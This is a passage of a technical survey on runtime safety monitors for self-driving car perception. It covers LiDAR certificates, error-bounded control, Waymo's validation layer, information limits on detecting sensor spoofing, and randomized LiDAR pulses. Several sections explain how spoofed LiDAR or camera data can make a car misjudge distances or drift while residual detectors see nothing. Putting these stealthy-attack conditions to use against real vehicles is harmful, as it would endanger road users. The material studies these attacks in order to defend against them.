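The researchers also built certificates for lane lines. The monitor checks that the reported lines are parallel, are a normal lane width apart, and match visible markings in a camera image. It caught several false lane lines in recordings from cars running OpenPilot, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded. Another version uses LiDAR readings to check that the lines lie on the ground, since a strip of sunlight on a barrier can look like a lane line. The algorithm that locates the ground is then part of the trusted base.

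### What the proofs cover

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the LiDAR monitor's code correctly checks what its specification requires. They also proved that a certificate that meets the specification rules out obstacles larger than the permitted gaps. The central step of this second proof is that if neighboring points on a line are at most 20 centimeters apart, any segment longer than that between the two ends of the line must contain at least one of the points. The team proved this step by hand and used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to confirm it for 3 to 99 points.

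The proofs apply to a slightly later version of the code than the one on the race car, though the team says the two are functionally the same. The proofs don't cover the signatures, which the team left out of the LiDAR trial. In a separate timing test, the fastest method signed and verified 100 readings in 1.4 milliseconds, while two standard public-key methods took 500 to 800 milliseconds.

The proven property is also weaker than "the lane is clear". A thin pole could stand undetected between the readings. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same gap, so the monitor would stop the car for either. Because every pulse starts at the LiDAR, the region the readings cover narrows toward the car. Readings that span a 3.6-meter lane at 26.25 meters cover only the middle 1.4 meters at 10 meters, which is less than the width of a car. A stationary object near the edge would have blocked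 an earlier certificate, but a pedestrian who has just stepped off the curb might not block the current one. A wider imaginary wall would cover more of the lane near the car, but parked cars would cause more needless stops.

### A genuine signature on a forged reading

Certified control removes the perception software from the trusted base but leaves the sensors in it. A signed reading, like a signed message from another car, has a known source but can still be wrong, because the light the LiDAR received may not have been a genuine reflection. Someone outside the car could therefore fool the monitor by forging laser pulses. Jackson and colleagues' claim that even a malicious agent couldn't make the monitor accept an unsafe situation as safe holds for malicious software between the sensor and the monitor, but not for this attack.

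Some spoofing would still fail. The attack that erased LiDAR points across an angle of up to 45° leaves a gap, and the monitor would reject a certificate with a gap in the lane. The car would then stop instead of driving into the hidden object. But if the forged pulses made the LiDAR report distant points in place of a pedestrian, those points would carry valid signatures and could fill the gap. This would require more precise control than erasing points, and Jackson and colleagues did not test it.

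The way a certificate represents empty space can make spoofing easier. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues extend the design to moving traffic. The main system groups the readings into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor then checks that each object's points are close together and move consistently, that every part of the view ahead has a reading, and that nothing is within the stopping distance. In a simulated scene based on the 2018 Uber crash, the monitor detected that a crossing bicycle was too close and would have triggered emergency braking. The check only distinguishes the road from other objects, so repeated changes to an object's label would not have affected it.

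Guajardo and colleagues want the evidence to depend on the presence of readings, never on their absence. But pulses aimed at the sky don't return, so the certificate has to represent them as points at infinite distance. If a real LiDAR did this, a surface that absorbed the pulses or an attack that suppressed the reflections could look the same as open sky. The team tested the design only in simulation, and its checks don't account for sensor noise or missing points.

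### Acting safely for every state within ε

Ordinary perception errors are often small, and a controller can allow for them if it has a reliable upper limit on their size. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) calls this limit ε and requires an action to be safe for every state within ε of the estimated state.

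The car that needs 26.25 meters to stop may continue only while the estimated distance to a stationary obstacle is more than 26.25 meters plus ε. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 meters, the car must start braking when the obstacle appears to be 28.25 meters away. It then stops in time even if the obstacle is really 2 meters closer. Underestimating the distance only makes the car brake early, so Bansal and colleagues insist on a strict limit for overestimates.

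The general method uses a safety margin that is positive when the system is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus the stopping distance. It allows only commands that satisfy

*rate of change of margin + α × margin ≥ ε × (A + B × size of command)*

Without the term on the right, this is a standard control barrier function. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking as it approaches zero, and α sets how fast it may shrink. The term on the right adds a reserve for perception error. A and B measure how sensitive the calculation is to small errors in the state. The reserve grows with the size of the command because the effect of a larger command is harder to predict from an inaccurate estimate. The software then chooses the permitted command closest to the one from the normal controller. If ε is too large, there may be no permitted command.

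Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway that had to stay upright. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, the standard method let the Segway leave its safe range, while theirs kept it inside. They then estimated the tilt from camera images with a model trained on 800 examples, with the same result. The largest error with their method in that run was 0.201, slightly more than the ε of 0.2 they had assumed, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

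Finding a trustworthy ε is the hard part. A model's average error is not enough, because a single large error can cause a crash. For one class of learned models, Dean and colleagues use a limit of the form

*error ≤ L × γ + σ / √(number of training examples within γ of the current state)*

Here γ is the radius of the neighborhood, L reflects how much the model's error can vary across it, and σ reflects noise in the training data. Quadrupling the number of nearby examples halves the second term. The limit therefore depends on collecting enough data near every state the system may enter.

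### How spoofing voids the limit

Dean and colleagues assume that the measurement depends only on the true state, so the same scene always produces the same image. If an attacker spoofs the sensor, the measurement also depends on the attacker, so an ε measured on genuine data no longer bounds the error.

In an experiment by Hallyburton and colleagues, forged LiDAR points made a detector report a car about 7 meters farther away than it was. Suppose the car ahead is stationary and the error stays at 7 meters. With ε set to 2 meters, the controller starts braking at a reported distance of 28.25 meters, when the real distance is only 21.25 meters. The braking car needs 26.25 meters to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 28 km/h. The controller followed its rule, but the rule was designed for errors of at most 2 meters.

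Setting ε to 7 meters would cover this attack but not a larger one, and the extra distance would slow the car on every drive. No value of ε helps if the attack hides the obstacle completely, because then there is no estimated distance to correct.

A consistency check can sometimes provide a limit on perception error that holds under attack. For sideways position, a controller could use the lane-line check's limit of about 0.7 meters as its ε until the check raises an alarm, unless the attacker has also misled the lane detector.

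### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo already checks proposed actions in its driverless cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories, or planned paths, from its generative model. The August 2026 post adds that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop".

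Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That makes it very different from a monitor with 32 lines of code. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, Waymo seems to have given up some verifiability to make the layer more tolerant and sensitive. Some parts, such as a limit on acceleration, may still be simple enough to prove correct, but Waymo has not published the design.

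The August post calls the layer independent but doesn't say which data it uses. In the December post, Waymo says that its main model, the Waymo Foundation Model, combines camera, LiDAR and radar data into a list of objects and other features, which support safety validation while the car is driving. Another part of the same model produces "signals for trajectory validation". This suggests that the layer gets at least some of its information from the perception model whose errors it would need to catch. If that model missed a pedestrian and the layer had no other source, a path through the pedestrian would pass the check. The layer could still reject a path that was dangerous given the objects on the list.

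Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai made a similar point in defense of extra sensors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*: "The AI can only make sense of what it sees." A validation layer has the same limit. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo promotes also benefit the company commercially because of its long head start.

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes another kind of redundancy, in which the car has two computing units that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other fails. This protects against a broken computer, but if both units run the same perception model on the same sensor data, they will make the same mistakes.

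Waymo has not published how often the layer blocks a safe trajectory or lets a dangerous one through. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program and its remote assistance program. These audits are useful but don't replace error rates for the layer. A more direct test would be to delete real obstacles from the perception model's output in simulation and count how often the layer still stops the car. Bansal and colleagues tested their own monitor in simulation by introducing detection faults of this kind.

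## Limits that hold for every downstream check

A cardboard cutout of a pedestrian, 0.9 meters tall and 10 meters ahead, fills the same part of a camera image as a real pedestrian 1.8 meters tall and 20 meters ahead. If the cutout is good enough, the two images are identical, and software that receives only the image has to treat them the same way. A larger network or a second model doesn't change this, because it uses the same pixels.

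The same argument applies whenever a forged input is identical to one that a real scene could produce. A check that flags the forgery will also flag the real scene. The input here means everything the check receives, including earlier frames, other sensors and the vehicle's motion. If a phantom car looks perfect in the LiDAR data but the camera shows an empty road, the input as a whole doesn't match any real scene.

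Few forgeries are perfect, so it helps to measure how much a forged input must differ from a genuine one before a check reliably detects it.

### How similarity limits the detection rate

Suppose a check uses the difference between the camera and LiDAR measurements of the distance to the car ahead. The table gives invented probabilities for normal driving and for an attack.

| Gap between the two distances | Normal driving | Under attack |
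|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 60% |
| Medium | 25% | 25% |
| Large | 5% | 15% |

A check that flags only large gaps has a true positive rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 5%, a difference of 10 percentage points. Flagging medium gaps as well adds 25 points to both rates, so the difference stays the same. No other rule does better. The largest possible difference is the total variation between the two distributions:

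*total variation = half the sum, over all possible inputs, of |probability under attack − probability in normal driving|*

In the table, this is half of 10 + 0 + 10 points, or 0.1. Because every check amounts to a choice of which inputs to flag, all checks obey the same limit:

*true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation*

A total variation of 0 means no check can do better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect check exists.

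Nobody can list the probability of every possible camera image, so theorists often work with another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is easier to calculate for long sequences of readings:

*KL divergence = average, over inputs under attack, of ln(probability under attack / probability in normal driving)*

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

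*total variation ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)*

If the KL divergence is 0.02, the total variation is at most √0.01, or 0.1. A check with a 5% false alarm rate then catches at most 15% of attacks, and one with a 1% rate catches at most 11%. The true limit is often lower. In the table, the KL divergence is about 0.07, so the inequality gives a bound of 0.19, almost twice the actual total variation.

The data processing inequality extends these limits to everything downstream, because no computation on the input can increase the KL divergence or the total variation. Boxes, tracks and residuals are all computed from the sensor data, so they can't separate attacks from normal driving better than the sensor data can. The alarm is also computed from the sensor data, and applying the inequality directly to it in the example gives a stricter limit. A check with 5% false alarms can then catch just under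 10% of attacks at most.

Computation can also remove differences present in the sensor data. A detector may turn a real car and a phantom of 60 points into identical boxes, so a check that receives only the boxes cannot tell them apart. CARLO can reject the phantom because it examines the point cloud. A check should therefore have access to the rawest data it can process in time.

Small differences can add up over time. When frames are independent, their KL divergences add, so ten frames at 0.02 each total 0.2, and the limit on total variation rises from 0.1 to 0.32. After 100 frames, or ten seconds at 10 frames a second, the limit reaches 1 and no longer rules out a perfect check. Successive frames are usually too similar for evidence to build up this fast, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden still has to keep the total difference small over the whole attack.

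### A car that drifts while its data look normal

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) prove in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that, for some vehicles, an attacker can do this and still cause as much deviation as they like. In their model, the vehicle's state, such as its heading and position in the lane, depends on the previous state, the control command and random disturbances. The camera image depends only on the state, and other sensors measure parts of the state with some noise. A controller, which may be a neural network, turns the images and measurements into commands. A detector receives every measurement so far and the values that a perception network extracts from the images.

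The attacker replaces the sensor data with what the sensors would have delivered from a state slightly offset from the true one. For example, the car may be half a meter left of the lane's center while the data correspond to a car in the center. The controller then makes no correction, and the detector receives data that fit a normally driven car.

The vehicle's dynamics determine how that offset can change. In a linear system, commands affect the true and false states equally, so they cancel out of the offset. The offset therefore has to evolve as a real deviation would if nobody corrected it. If uncorrected deviations grow by 10% at each step, an offset of one millimeter becomes a meter in 73 steps. If they shrink by 10%, the offset shrinks toward zero, and the attacker can sustain it only by sending data that contradict the dynamics.

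Open-loop unstable systems, whose deviations grow unless corrected, are the most exposed to this attack. The faster the deviations grow, the sooner the system leaves the safe region. A hovering drone is an example, since an uncorrected tilt makes it drift faster and faster.

The main trace of the attack is the small jump in the data when the offset first appears. A controller that corrects disturbances quickly also removes the effects of this jump quickly, so Khazraei and colleagues conclude that better control can make an attack harder to detect.

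They consider an attack hidden if no detector's true positive rate ever exceeds its false positive rate by more than a chosen margin. They prove that this holds if the KL divergence over the whole sequence is at most

*ln(1 / (1 − margin²))*

For a margin of 0.1, this is about 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, 0.02 would be enough. An earlier definition limited only the average divergence per step, so evidence could keep accumulating until a detector flagged the attack.

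How well the attack stays hidden depends on what the attacker knows. The proofs assume the attacker fully knows the vehicle's dynamics, but they don't require knowledge of its noise levels. If the attacker can also estimate the vehicle's true state exactly, the margin can be as close to zero as the attacker likes. Attacking a linear system doesn't require this estimate, but on a nonlinear system, an attacker without it may have to choose between staying hidden and causing a large deviation.

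These conditions are sufficient for an attack but not necessary, so a vehicle that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues expect open-loop stability to provide some protection but don't analyze this formally.

### Two simulated attacks

Khazraei and colleagues first simulated a rod balanced upright on a fixed base. A network trained on 500 pictures estimated the rod's angle, and a learned controller used the camera images and the measured rotation speed to keep the rod upright. An attack that began with an offset of 0.001 tipped the rod into the unsafe region. The residuals stayed at their normal level when the attacker had a state estimate accurate to within 0.05, and also when the attacker used no estimate. A less accurate estimate made the attack easier to detect.

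The second simulation modeled a car keeping its lane at 25 meters per second. A chi-square test and a CUSUM, both set to a 5% false alarm rate, monitored the car's heading and the position extracted from the camera image. In 1,000 runs, both tests raised alarms about as often during the attack as before it, while the car moved away from the center of its lane.

The car's sideways motion is mildly unstable. The attack began with a heading offset of 0.001 radians, or about 0.06°. At that speed, this adds 2.5 centimeters of sideways movement every second, or 75 centimeters in half a minute. This drift resembles the slow ones that get past residual tests, but the proof also covers every other test on the same data.

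The simulation is weaker evidence than the proof. The researchers forged images by shifting the real ones a few pixels sideways. When a camera really moves, nearby objects shift across the image more than distant ones, so a detector that examined the whole image could have exposed the forgery, but neither test examined the whole image. The proof applies to all detectors only if the forged image is exactly what the camera would have captured from the false position.

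That assumption is demanding because the image on a real road also depends on other vehicles, shadows and rain, and the attacker would have to render all of them correctly from a slightly different viewpoint in every frame. Khazraei and colleagues prove that suitable images exist but not that anyone could produce them in time. The attacker's model of the dynamics would also have to account for the vehicle's load, tires and road surface.

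The attacker also has to control every sensor that could reveal the offset. If a satellite receiver outside the attacker's control measures the car's position accurately enough, its readings will contradict the false state. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that anyone could forge complete images from outside the vehicle, so they assume that the attacker has altered the camera's firmware or intercepted its connection to the controller. Signing the images inside the camera would expose changes made on the connection, but not changes made by the firmware before signing.

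### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

These information limits don't explain why small adversarial changes to an image are hard to detect. People still recognize a stop sign in the altered image, so the image contains enough information to label it correctly. The difficulty is building software that uses this information reliably.

Many researchers had hoped that flagging an altered image would be much easier than labeling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two problems are closely linked. Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance ε. It labels the original image correctly, and for any version altered by at most ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

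1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one, and the detector accepts the original. Any other image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the original. The detector never accepts a misclassified image within ε of the original, so the answer is correct.

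The same factor of two appeared in the results on redundant sensors, where a system that can detect errors in any 2q sensors can correct errors in any q. Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which follow the same rule.

The classifier is far too slow to use. A 32 × 32 pixel color image has 3,072 brightness values. If each can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, the number of images to search has more than 2,900 digits.

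Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. It is also too slow to run exactly, and it rejects some unaltered images.

### Checking a strong detection claim

Readers can use Tramèr's result to judge a detector without attacking it, by comparing its claimed accuracy at a distance ε with the accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector from 2019 had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, but the best classifier at the time had only 30% accuracy at that size.

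A reader can estimate the implied accuracy from error rates alone by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. For another CIFAR-10 detector, this gives 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier at half the distance. An AUC by itself isn't enough for this calculation.

None of these papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Weak test attacks more likely explain their results, especially since later attacks broke several of the detectors, including some of the ten that Carlini and Wagner bypassed. One paper claimed that a detector for handwritten digits could withstand changes larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. This is implausible because an attacker allowed to make changes that large could often turn a 3 into a genuine 8, which no detector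 could recognize as a forgery.

The comparison doesn't prove that a claim is false, because a classifier with unlimited computing time might be that good. Tramèr considers this unlikely, since a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Certified results also closely fit the factor of two. One certified classifier had 39% accuracy against changes of 4 brightness levels out of 255, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of 8.

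The result applies less to stickers on road signs, because it requires a measure of distance in which the combined size of two successive changes never exceeds the sum of their individual sizes. Patch size doesn't meet this requirement, since a single patch that covers two small ones in opposite corners has to cover most of the image. Tramèr leaves patches as an open problem. The comparison also requires the detector and the classifier to have the same data. A detector that uses LiDAR as well as a camera could legitimately outperform the best classifier that uses images alone.

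### Computing an answer after the attack

Tramèr's equivalence allows unlimited computing time and assumes that attackers make small changes. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, instead studied attackers who can submit any input but have limited computing resources. They compared detection, which flags bad inputs, with mitigation, in which the defender does extra work to answer correctly anyway. The two were equivalent for classification. For some generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, mitigation was possible but detection was not.

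The latest version, from October 2026, has a third author and a new title, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* In it, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss replace the two terms with more precise ones. In both new definitions, the defender publishes a trained model and a rule for flagging inputs but keeps the rule's random choices secret. The attacker studies the model and the rule before sending an input.

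In an adversarial defense, the published model has to answer the input. The defense works if, for every attacker within a set computing limit, either the model is mostly right or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from normal ones. In an active adversarial defense, the defender may compute a new answer after seeing the input, and much the same requirements apply to that answer.

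For classification, the extra step adds no fundamental advantage, because each input has only one correct label. If the newly computed label differs from the published model's label, at least one of them is wrong. The defender can therefore move the extra computation into the flagging rule and flag any input where the two labels differ. This turns an active defense into an ordinary one that uses about the same total computation.

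In a generative task, two different answers can both be valid, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. In driving, two models that disagree about whether a lane is empty can't both be right, but two planners can propose different safe paths. Testing a path against the known obstacles is therefore more informative than comparing it with another path.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructed an artificial task to prove that an active defense can be strictly stronger. The task is built around a long calculation that nobody can shortcut. Each input contains an intermediate result and a proof of how many steps it took. A valid answer must advance the calculation by at least the square root of that number, so an input at step 10,000 needs an answer at step 10,100 or later. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides the step number.

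A published model can't answer beyond the point its training reached. The attacker finds that point by repeatedly feeding the model its own answers, then encrypts the question the model failed on, so that it looks like any other input, and sends it. An active defender can continue the calculation from the result the attacker supplied. If training covered a million steps, this takes roughly a thousand more, ignoring smaller factors.

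The proof depends on several cryptographic assumptions, and nothing suggests that road scenes have this structure. The paper also cites a 2022 evaluation of practical defenses that do extra computation on each input. None of these defenses did better than fixed models against adaptive attacks.

### When the evidence is there but out of reach

The same paper describes a much simpler task in which a check has enough information to detect an attack but can't use it. Each normal input contains one bit, a 0 or a 1, in readable form and the same bit encrypted. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can label normal inputs correctly by copying the readable one. An attacker encrypts one random bit and puts another, unrelated readable bit beside it.

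The two bits differ in half of the attacks and never in normal inputs, so the total variation is 0.5. With unlimited computing time, a check could break the encryption and catch half of the attacks with no false alarms. If the encryption is secure, a check with realistic resources can do almost no better than guessing, and the model mislabels half of the attacker's inputs.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that every classification task that a model can learn within certain limits has either a working defense or an attack that fools every sufficiently small defender and looks normal to it. Each side's guarantee holds only against opponents with roughly the square root of its resources, such as a thousand units of computation to its million. The theorem doesn't establish which case applies to recognizing pedestrians. An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch, Turan and colleagues,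 2025), included a third possibility, a hidden watermark that lets a model's owner prove ownership.

### Getting new information

Real attackers are much less precise than these proofs allow, as Zhang and colleagues note about LiDAR spoofers. The information limits apply only to the data a check already has, and a vehicle can collect more.

Adding a sensor never reduces the total variation, because a check doesn't have to use the new data. How much the sensor helps depends on whether the attacker can forge matching data for it.

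Moving can help too. With the camera used in earlier examples, the cutout and the real pedestrian are both 65 pixels tall at first. After the car drives 5 meters, a real pedestrian would be 15 meters away and 86 pixels tall, while the cutout would be 5 meters away and 130 pixels tall. The attacker would have to shrink the cutout as the car approached to keep up the illusion. But if the object is real, those 5 meters are no longer available for braking. A drone can more easily move sideways for a second look.

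Small random movements by the vehicle would expose an attacker who replays a recording, because the recording wouldn't contain them. The attack that Khazraei and colleagues describe alters live data, so the forged images would show every movement the vehicle made, and the movements wouldn't expose the attack.

### Randomized laser pulses

A LiDAR can make its signal unpredictable by varying the timing of its pulses. Some units send pulses in pairs, change the interval for each pair, and accept only reflections with the matching interval. If there were ten equally likely intervals, an attacker who had to guess would get about 20 of 200 forged points accepted.

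*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks on LiDAR-based localization, supports this defense. It cites earlier work showing that randomized pulses are effective against forged points. It also notes that its own attack requires knowing the LiDAR's scanning pattern and may work less well on newer units with randomized timing or fingerprints.

The evidence for random timing and fingerprints is much less favorable when attacks hide objects. An attacker can flood the receiver with so many pulses that the real reflections are lost among them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that in earlier research, neither feature was enough to prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. Manufacturers originally added both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another.

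The two findings are compatible. Randomization disrupts the precise timing needed to forge a car at a chosen distance. But hiding a pedestrian only requires drowning out the reflections, and a dense stream of pulses will often contain a pair with the right interval by chance.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno et al., 2026) tries to close this gap with a second random property. Its LiDAR chip is designed to vary both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio is unchanged when they return. A forged pair has to match both the interval and the ratio.

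The team tested the idea with a pedestrian 40 meters away. Under attack, every measurement failed without the new check, while 73% succeeded with it, enough to make the pedestrian visible again. But the prototype did not yet send randomized pairs. Instead, the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data. They worked indoors and tested only one kind of attack, which had not been adapted to the check.

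Nonaka and colleagues also note that their method doesn't stop an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses, since these carry a valid fingerprint. If the LiDAR changes the fingerprint with every shot, relayed pulses can only create objects that appear farther away than the relay, because a relay can only add delay.
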